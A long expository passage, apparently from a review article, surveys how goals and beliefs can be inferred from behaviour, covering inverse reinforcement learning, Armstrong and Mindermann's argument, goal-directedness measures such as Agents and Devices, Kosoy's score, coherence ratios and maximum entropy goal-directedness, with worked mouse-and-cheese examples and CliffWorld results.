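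These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as program length still doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its input, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. To cover the other artificial pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that a planner can read the code of its reward function.

They also make a stronger conjecture, that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the artificial ones, because it would have to specify which parts of our behaviour are biases and how large they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must separate this bias from a real taste for chocolate. People also disagree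 about what is rational. When asked about Allais's lotteries, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This argument is weaker than the other two. It shows that a reasonable description of a person is long, but so is any program that reproduces her behaviour, and the shortest such program may well work by representing her goals and biases. If so, the reasonable pair could be among the simplest. One could also divide the history of the universe into trivial initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But this reply doesn't help with the reversed signs. To rule out the mouse that hates cheese, we need to assume that agents usually act to further their goals.

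### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want. We don't yet know how many an observer needs. A modeller can easily exclude a goal that ranks everything equally, or require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. But the modeller can get around the second rule by using one artificial planner-reward pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

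Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent chooses well apart from random error. This assumption rules out the mouse that hates cheese, but it goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone may want to exercise but put it off every evening. Random errors would average out over a hundred evenings, so the model assigns a high probability to her not wanting to exercise. Some researchers instead model specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing immediate rewards, and infer them together with the goal. This works better than assuming random error if they include the right biases.

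The agent's internal workings are another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may be trusting the odds because she wants to win his money, or she may be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens and calling because she wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either explanation.

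If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually holds that estimate, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain. We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. That would usually settle the matter, but only because we already assume that people try to get what they want.

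A few labelled examples might be enough to separate preferences from biases. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people tell an algorithm that certain behaviours are biases, and it then learns the rest from novels and psychology papers. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this. The algorithm treats a psychology paper as just another human behaviour and doesn't learn what it means. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the labels don't determine where the boundary between biases and preferences lies.

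In the comments on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who puts off exercise may still approve of a plan that makes her exercise. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison separates preferences from biases only if biases vary more than preferences do between acting and approving. Martin expects that the algorithm would still need some labels.

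### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

A small error in the assumed choice rule can produce a large error in the inferred goal. In the earlier example, an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 inferred from a mouse's choices between a short and a long route that square y was worth between 0.66 and 0.73. If the mouse actually discounts at 0.8 per step, the same choices imply that y is worth between 0.41 and 0.51. The observer can't detect her error from these choices, because her model fits both of them perfectly.

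In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from a standard choice rule before an observer who assumes that rule infers the wrong reward. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong noise level, which rescales the rewards but doesn't change which policy is best. But under the standard rules, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead the observer to infer the wrong reward. In a follow-up paper, they concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

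### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows an agent's goal can try to infer its beliefs, but one environment isn't enough for this either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example. A medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and correctly predicts their effects on its current patients. It then gets new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen.

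| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Two-fifths of patients already have that blood pressure, and the two models give the same predictions for them. The models differ on how the other patients would respond if the drug brought them to that blood pressure, which nobody has observed. The AI will therefore choose B if it uses the first model and A if it uses the second. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can still predict in such cases.

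Observing the AI's choice after the drug would settle this question. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised the idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent that is informed of changes to its environment and makes nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of them. The observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its policy after every change. By mixing two changes in different proportions until the agent's decision switches, the observer can calculate the probabilities that would make the two decisions equally good. Repeating this recovers the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility, with an error that shrinks as the agent gets closer to optimal. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables on which its utility depends, and that some of the changes alter the best decision.

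*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel and colleagues, instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Suppose a mouse's steps to the right succeed with probability 0.8. The observer gives the mouse a goal it can meet either by pressing the left lever and then making at most seven successful steps in ten attempts, or by pressing the right lever and then making more than seven. More than seven steps succeed 68% of the time, so a competent mouse presses the right lever. If the threshold is raised to eight, at most eight steps succeed 62% of the time, so the mouse presses the left lever. From these two choices, the observer can infer that a step succeeds with probability between 0.74 and 0.84.

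Longer sequences give more precise estimates. The theorem requires an agent that achieves every goal up to a certain length with nearly the highest possible probability. It also requires a finite, fully observable environment with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can reach any state from any other. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't reveal its transition probabilities in this way.

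Both theorems recover a model that is close to the truth, because an agent with seriously mistaken beliefs would fail at some of the tasks. They therefore don't cover the mouse that hasn't noticed the moving floor. The same kind of questioning could reveal the mouse's false belief if the mouse chose well given its beliefs, but the observer would have to assume that it did, rather than infer it from the mouse's success.

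*Subjective Causality* (2024), by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont, derives an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences, as Savage did for probabilities. The preferences are over interventions, which set some variables to chosen values. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, a causal model, a probability distribution over background factors and a utility function together explain them. The causal model represents the agent's beliefs, so it need not be true. Halpern and Piermont also determine when this model is unique.

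*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) proves a related theorem for actions given as descriptions, such as "raise the minimum wage to $15", which leave open what else would change. Two policymakers may disagree about the rise because one expects businesses to close. Bjorndahl and Halpern treat each policymaker as imagining the closest situation in which the minimum wage is $15, and infer what counts as closest for her from how she ranks the available actions. The observer can then tell what side effects she expects without assuming that she is right.

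Both theorems still require a consistent ranking of all the actions they cover. Comparing an agent's beliefs with the true effects of those actions can show that the beliefs are wrong, but if the agent's preferences violate the axioms, the theorems provide no model of its beliefs.

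## Weighing a goal explanation against simpler ones

Methods for recovering goals and beliefs assume that a system has them. If we apply these methods to the ball on the tilted row, we conclude that it wants to reach square 5. Whether to believe this depends on how well we could explain the ball's motion without mentioning goals. One way to compare the two explanations is by length, so that we prefer the utility function only if it is shorter to state than the behaviour itself.

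### What a goal saves

Suppose a mouse lives in a maze of ten by ten squares, with exactly one route between any two of them. The mouse and the cheese can be on any two different squares, which gives 9,900 situations. Naming one of four moves takes two bits, so a complete table of the mouse's moves takes 19,800 bits. But if the mouse always takes the route to the cheese, a much shorter description is enough. A map of the maze takes 180 bits, one for each place where a wall could separate two neighbouring squares. A program that assigns value only to cheese and searches for the route might take 200 characters, or about 1,600 bits. The map and program together take about 1,780 bits, less than a tenth of what the table takes.

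Shah's utility function is no shorter than the policy's lookup table, because it gives a point for each move in the table and so has to contain the table. For most policies, no other utility function is much shorter either. *Goals and short descriptions*, a blog post, points out that most lookup tables are incompressible, which means that no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it. There are far fewer short programs than tables, so fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by even 10 bits.

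The twitching robot has a short utility function, but "always twitch" is even shorter, as Fernandez's comparison of two programs showed. Similarly, a goal adds little to an explanation of the mouse's behaviour in the row of five squares, because "step towards the cheese" is at least as short as "get to the cheese". That rule fails in the maze, where walls often force the mouse to walk away from the cheese first.

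However, the table is only one way to describe the mouse's behaviour directly. The route-finding program is another, because it also outputs every move. The length of the shortest program that produces something is called its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. A goal, a map and an instruction to maximise together form a program for the policy, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the goal-free explanation may use any program, a goal explanation can therefore never be shorter than it. A useful comparison has to restrict the goal-free explanation, for instance by limiting the rules it may use or by adding a penalty for computing time.

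### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, restrict the rules. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A "device" is a system that one describes by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" is one that one describes by what it optimises. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each kind of description a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives

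P(agent given the path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents in the model, and M_d is the same average over all the devices.

The tests use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation uses only the map and one path. A device reacts to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. That gives 24 combinations and almost 300 trillion possible rules. The device model learns the rule as the path unfolds. The first time a combination occurs, the model gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move whenever that combination recurs, the model gives that move a probability of 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third.

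An agent wants one of the four balloons, each with prior probability 1/4. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and another move with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If every step has a single best move, 20 perfect steps towards a balloon have a probability of 1/21 if the agent wants that balloon, while 20 random moves would match them less than once in a trillion attempts.

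The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower is better. Each number is also the length of the shortest code for the path under that model, up to a change of units.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
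| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if the goal can change | Depends on the agent model |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path to the blue balloon takes nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach and the device rules explain the path even less well than the goal does. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower's path better than any of the four goals, even though one might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls.

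The last two rows show how much the result depends on the candidate explanations. The same path looks like a device's if an agent must keep its goal, but like an agent's if it may switch goals. For the random path, one class of explanation gets a probability of 92% even though both fit poorly, because the probability only compares the two classes. A model that gives each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, better than either explanation. The list of goals also limits the comparison, since a triangle that walked efficiently to an unmarked corner would have no matching goal in it.

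Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to Dennett's examples. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. A neural network trained to play Go may choose its moves without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it has to list a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the system plans internally.

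### Rare success and simple goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, scores a complete policy instead of one path. Her *The Learning Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* gives several versions of the score. The one that measures how rarely a random policy would do as well is

g′(π) = sup_{U,M} ( log 1/Pr_{π′∼ξ}[E_{ζ_M π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M π}[U]] − K(U, M) ).

The terms have the following meanings:

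- π is the policy under test, and U is a candidate utility function over complete histories, with values from 0 to 1.
- M is a universal programming language, and ζ_M is a set of prior beliefs that favours environments with short programs in M. Different choices of M represent different beliefs that the agent might have.
- E_{ζ_M π}[U] is the expected utility of following π, given those beliefs.
- ξ is a probability distribution over policies that favours short programs. Pr is the chance that a policy π′ drawn from it does at least as well as π.
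- K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes the utility function and the language together.
- "sup" means that the score uses whichever U and M give the highest value, or the limit if no pair reaches it.

With base-2 logarithms, the first term is measured in bits. If one random policy in a million does as well as π, the term is about 20. If the utility function and beliefs take 12 bits to describe, the score is about 20 − 12 = 8.

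To show what the subtraction does, we can simplify ξ to a uniform draw from the 64 policies of the mouse in the row. Only one policy is best at reaching the cheese from every square, so it scores log 64 = 6 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the goal. If the utility function is constant, every policy does equally well and scores 0 bits. Shah's function scores 6 bits but takes 6 bits to write down, one for each move in the table, which leaves 0.

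Drawing policies with equal probability would also give 6 bits to the policy of always going right, with square 5 as its goal. Kosoy's ξ prevents this by favouring short programs. "Always go right" is a short program, so it is drawn often, and a random program that does as well is not rare. The same is true of "step towards the cheese", so the simple mouse gets a low score too. Kosoy's measure gives high scores for competence that would be hard to get without the goal, which small creatures have little of.

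Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which replaces the rarity of good policies with the length of the shortest one:

g(π) = sup_{U,M} ( min K(π′) − K(U, M) ),

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. She calls this the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. Its highest possible score, infinity, goes to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and maximises expected utility. No program can compute what AIXI does, so no finite program does as well.

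The definition gives low scores even to strong agents if their programs are short. The minimum can't exceed K(π), because π does as well as itself. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end needs only the rules, the goal of winning and an instruction to search, so with winning as its utility function it scores at most about the length of the search instruction. A commenter on Kosoy's post argued more generally that a short program can approximate AIXI extremely closely and still score low. Kosoy agreed that this was important and called the present definition a toy model. A more realistic version would also take computing time into account, which would give the chess program a higher score because its goal is quick to state but its moves take an enormous time to work out.

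Kosoy hopes this approach can answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity doesn't reveal an agent's preferences. The measure gives no credit to their artificial reward for following the policy, because that reward is about as complex as the policy itself. It also excludes the explanation that the mouse hates cheese, but only because it assumes that agents score well on their own utility functions. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's utility function is unique apart from local changes of scale. She then found the conjecture false as stated, since one can set the utility of everything after a rejected action to zero without changing what the agent does. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't show how bad the rejected options were.

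### Drawing a reward first

Another approach compares two ways of producing a policy at random. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, define the coherence of a policy as

P(policy, if one draws a reward function and then a policy optimal for it) / P(policy, if one draws a policy directly).

A score above 1 means the policy is more common among optimal policies than among random ones. In the simplest version, every reward is an independent random number between −1 and 1.

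In the earlier world with two states, A and B, rewards can be attached to the states. Half of all reward draws then make A better than B, so "always A" is the only optimal policy, and in the other half the only optimal policy is "always B". Drawing a policy directly instead gives each of the four policies a probability of 0.25.

| Policy | Drawn through a reward | Drawn directly | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
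| Always A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The simple coherence theorem discussed earlier also rejects "stay" and "swap", but the ratio gives a score instead of a pass or fail. The ratio doesn't reject the ball, however. Suppose that only the two end squares in the row of five have rewards and the discount factor is 0.9. Rolling right from all three inner squares is optimal for about 35% of reward draws. Drawing a policy directly produces those moves one time in eight, so the ball scores 2.8. The ratio compares the goal explanation with pure chance, which makes "right, right, right" no likelier than any other three moves. It leaves out the short rule "always go right", which Orseau and colleagues' devices and Kosoy's ξ would take into account.

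Calculating the ratio directly is hard even in small worlds, since ten states and four actions give about a million policies. Xu and colleagues therefore mix equal numbers of policies from the two sources and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). For "always A", a perfect classifier would give 2/3, so the coherence is again (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

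The experiment used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. Each action led to one known state, and the agent could always stay where it was. Half of the environments had an optimal policy, and the other half had a policy with randomly chosen actions. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of policy using features of the policy and the environment, but not the rewards. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, which random policies did more often. The second was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visited, which was higher for optimal policies, and the third was the distance to the loop in which the policy ended up. Combining features improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

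Xu and colleagues connect these features with keeping options open and seeking power, but a simpler explanation also fits. A random policy stays put in many states by chance, while staying put is optimal only where the reward is high. The classifier can succeed by using this difference, without detecting anything like a plan. There was also little to detect in environments where actions had random effects. When Xu and colleagues drew 10,000 reward functions for one such environment, even the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones.

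### Sparse rewards and a failed test

A reward function that assigns a separate number to every transition can be very complicated. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, therefore put more weight on sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero almost everywhere. They pick a number of states or transitions, give only those a random reward and then draw a near-optimal policy. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it this way, divided by the probability of drawing it directly. One can also divide by its probability under ordinary dense rewards, to measure how sparse its goals are given that it seems to have some. The first post had already tried both versions.

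In the ten-state environments, the classifiers could distinguish policies for sparse rewards from random policies, but not from policies for dense rewards. Xu and Rivera had more success in Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in every state, and their classifiers learned to separate the two groups.

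Xu and Rivera then tested whether their classifiers had learned to recognise goals. They took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the scores, but they hardly changed. Xu and Rivera accept that the classifiers were measuring something else, perhaps how often the policy stays in one place, and call these experiments inconclusive. John Wentworth had suggested the underlying criterion in a comment on the first post. Like the simple coherence theorem, it requires the agent's choices to fit some ranking of states with no payoff along the way.

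A reply to Wentworth suggests a more direct check. Suppose a region has several exits and an agent gains only by leaving it. The check is whether the agent always takes the shortest path to its chosen exit, and whether its choices between exits at different distances fit a single ranking. This would need no classifier and could still work despite a few contradictions.

Xu and Rivera also tried to apply the idea to language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on maths problems, with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), on ten random tokens or on only one. A classifier that read the models' internal activations correctly ranked the models by how sparse their feedback was, even on a second set of problems. But the classifier was detecting how the researchers had trained the models, and the experiment had no optimal policies to compare the models with, so it doesn't show that feedback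 on a single token gives a model a goal.

### What the modeller has to choose

The choice of programming language matters most for simple systems. Translating a program into another language adds at most a translator's length to it, so changing the language shifts Kosoy's g by no more than a fixed amount. This amount is small relative to a score of a million bits but could reverse the conclusion drawn from a score of ten bits. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function, and she expects the inferred utility function to become stable only for highly agentic policies.

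In *Agents and Devices*, the prior can decide the result before any data arrive. The most general version gives every device program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Some of these programs contain an interpreter that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so every agent can also be described as a device, with a program that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The odds in favour of an agent therefore have a fixed upper limit, however long one watches. Penalising devices for computing time removes this limit, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the agent model is not penalised for the time it spends planning. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, though the factor of two does not follow from the theory.

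The coherence ratio depends on whether rewards are attached to states or to transitions. With transition rewards, "stay" in the two-state world can be optimal, as it was earlier with a penalty for moving. Its score rises from 0 to about 0.12 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent cares only about the next step, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal, so each scores 1.

Kosoy's measure is also impossible to compute, since it requires a search over all computable utility functions and the exact length of the shortest program for each. The version of *Agents and Devices* with four balloons is easy to compute, because it only requires solving the maze once for each goal and then going through the path. The coherence ratio is computable in a small world, but Taxi has 500 states and six actions. For worlds of that size, the classifier's estimate replaces the ratio, and the failed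 test shows how much the two can differ.

Competent agents that make mistakes are also a problem for the exact form of the coherence ratio. If a policy does well in nine states out of ten but in the tenth makes a move that no reward function would make optimal along with the others, it scores 0, the same as "stay". Xu and Rivera therefore also sample policies that come close to the best achievable reward, though someone has to decide how close. Kosoy's g′ needs no such threshold. A chess player that does better than all but one in a thousand random programs scores about 10 bits before the complexity of its goal is subtracted, and one that does better than all but one in a million scores about 20.

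*Agents and Devices* models mistakes with ε, which gives the same penalty to an agent that takes a route one step too long as to one that walks into a trap. MacDermott and colleagues instead adapt the noisy choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, under which mistakes that lose more utility are less likely.

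## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An agent's competence affects how often it makes serious mistakes, but an observer usually doesn't know how competent it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider agents with a given utility function at every level of competence, and pick the one that best predicts what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better this prediction is than uniform guessing. It follows Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that they help us predict its behaviour.

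### Calculating the score

The observer first draws a causal model and picks a decision and a target. For the mouse in the middle of the row, the decision is its move and the target is whether it gets the cheese. She then proposes a utility function of the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. This utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, so nothing in the maze has to correspond to it.

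Next, the observer works out which expected utilities some policy could achieve, which here run from −1 to +1. For each one, she takes the most random policy that achieves it. An expected utility of 0.6, for example, requires the mouse to find the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse could head for the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side the cheese is on, or it could find the cheese every time on the right and 60% of the time on the left. The first policy is more random, with an average entropy of 0.50 against 0.34. She uses that one because wanting cheese gives the mouse no reason to treat the two sides differently.

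Finally, she finds which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′} E_π[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that it produces.
- π′ ranges over the most random policies, one or more for each achievable expected utility.
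- The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, s is what the system observes, d is what it does and n is the number of options. Logarithms are natural.

With a single decision, every candidate π′ has the softmax form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is the rationality parameter, and it equals 1/λ for the noisy agent described earlier. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, a large β makes it choose the best option almost every time, and a negative β makes it favour worse options.

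Take the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. If β = log 2, then exp(β) = 2 and exp(−β) = 1/2, so the formula gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. This matches the mouse exactly. The average log probability of its moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50,

while uniform guessing gets log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with an infinite β, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

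MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the first mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the evidence adds up to 20 × 0.19, or odds of about 47 to 1. Twenty perfect trials give odds of about a million to 1.

If the observer has recordings of runs instead of the policy, she can average over the runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any fixed β. But if she also chooses β to fit the same runs, the estimate is too high on average. After one run, some extreme value of β predicts the mouse's only move perfectly, so even a mouse that chooses by coin toss scores 0.69. She needs many runs, or one set to choose β and another to calculate the score.

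### Scale, bounds and influence

MEG doesn't change if we shift or rescale the utility function. A common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning puts the utility straight into the softmax formula with β = 1, so its score depends on the utility function's scale. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the shortcut gives a predictive score of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, although the mouse's behaviour is the same. For the 80% mouse, the same change lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MEG avoids this because doubling the utilities halves the best β.

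The result also covers multiplication by a negative number, so a mouse that avoids the cheese every time scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but a mouse that likes cheese and hasn't noticed the moving floor would also score −0.69.

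The score lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. One choice between two options can therefore score at most 0.69, and ten such choices at most 6.93. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy scores the maximum.

If several policies achieve a goal equally well, following one of them is weaker evidence of pursuing that goal. Suppose a mouse chooses between four rooms, A to D, and always enters A. If only A contains cheese, its goal-directedness score is log 4, or 1.39. If A and B both contain cheese, a perfectly competent but otherwise random mouse would enter each half the time, so the score falls to log(1/2) − log(1/4) = 0.69. The score is 0.29 with cheese in three rooms and 0 with cheese in all four.

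A decision also scores 0 if it has no causal influence on the target. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random one is uniform guessing. The mouse that cannot move its cheese scores 0 for the goal of having the cheese on square 5, even though all its policies are optimal for it. Indifference, which fits every policy, scores 0 for the same reason.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. In a grid without cheese, a hungry mouse and an indifferent one both score 0 for seeking cheese, whatever they do. These scores are acceptable if they measure evidence of the goal, since neither mouse's behaviour could provide any in that grid.

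The paper also describes a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggests that the result depends on how we formalise the mouse's influence. But if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, the formula gives 0 even when the causal diagram has an arrow from the move to the outcome. The mouse could score more than 0 if utility may also depend on its route.

### Choosing a target without knowing the utility

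An observer may suspect that a system is trying to influence something without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences. In such cases, they calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions: one that assigns more utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns more to not getting it, and one that assigns the same to both.

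The result then depends mostly on the choice of target. The table shows the scores of four mice, again with a single move and the cheese equally likely to be on either side.

| Mouse | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: where it ends up | Target: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
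| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns separate the mouse that follows the cheese from the one that always goes right. The last column doesn't, because the two facts together determine where the cheese was and which way the mouse went. A utility function of both can copy the policy, as in Shah's recipe, so every deterministic mouse scores 0.69.

The same thing happens if the target is the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. They avoid this by excluding actions from the target, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

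Even with a restricted target, the ball on the tilted row gets a perfect score for the goal of reaching the right-hand end, if the modeller counts "left" as one of the ball's options. Like the coherence ratio, MEG compares a goal only with chance.

### Means that look like ends

The mouse that always enters room A when both A and B contain cheese has a score of 0.69 towards cheese but 1.39 towards being in a particular room. The room therefore looks more like its goal than the cheese does, even if the mouse cares about rooms only because of the cheese.

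MacDermott and colleagues prove that this is an instance of a general rule. If a set of variables blocks every path in the causal diagram between the decisions and the target, the system scores at least as high towards those variables as towards the target. They call the resulting goals pseudo-terminal, because a terminal goal is one an agent wants for its own sake.

The proof gives each room the average utility of what follows from entering it:

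u(room) = Σ P(outcome given room) × U(outcome).

If A contains cheese with probability 0.9, for example, its utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether we assign utility to rooms or to cheese. We can therefore make any prediction from a goal about rooms that we can make from a goal about cheese. A goal about rooms may also distinguish A from B, which a goal about cheese cannot.

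The condition about paths matters. In the row of squares, being on the correct side is a means to the cheese, but the mouse that follows the cheese scores 0 towards its final position, because it wants to be on the right only when the cheese is there. The cheese's position affects both the mouse's move and whether the mouse finds the cheese, so one path bypasses the mouse's final position.

When the condition holds, an observer doesn't have to wait for a distant goal to be achieved. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a system with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. But the observer can't infer from a high score that the system would still want the means if they stopped leading to the end.

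### Finding the best fit

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the softmax formula uses the total value Q of each action instead of its immediate utility. The algorithm starts from the last decision and works backwards with

Q_t(d, s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′, s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the options d′ available there. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, exactly one most random policy achieves each possible expected utility, and that it has this form. The search over policies is therefore only a search for β.

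The algorithm raises β when the actual system achieves more utility than the model with the current β, and lowers it when the system achieves less. The 80% mouse achieves 0.6 on average. The model achieves 0 at β = 0, 0.76 at β = 1 and 0.6 at β = log 2, so log 2 is the best value. Prediction quality has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak. For a perfect mouse, β increases without limit, but the score converges and is already 0.69 to two decimal places at β = 3.

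If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights along with β, raising the utility of outcomes that the system reaches more often than the model does. This search can stop at a utility function that no small change improves, even if a very different one would predict better. The function it finds still belongs to the class, so its score is a lower bound on MEG, the highest score in the class. The bound is approximate if the observer estimates the expected utilities from samples.

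Both algorithms require the observer to run other policies in the same environment. Recordings alone are not enough to calculate MEG, because the model's predictions depend on what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

### Experiments in a windy grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. It gets a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated MEG for this reward, and separately for an unknown utility over states, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

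The first experiment used policies that make a random move with probability ε and an optimal move otherwise.

| ε | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, except that the score for the known reward rises very slightly at the end. The gap in the first row is more surprising, since a policy that plays optimally 90% of the time scores only 2.4 for the reward it optimises. This is probably because the softmax model assigns a much lower probability to a step off the cliff than to a wasted step, while these policies make both mistakes equally often. A few steps off the cliff then force β down, which makes the predictions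 worse everywhere else. A fitted utility function can make the cliff less bad and keep β high. A low score for a known goal may therefore mean that the model of mistakes is wrong rather than the goal.

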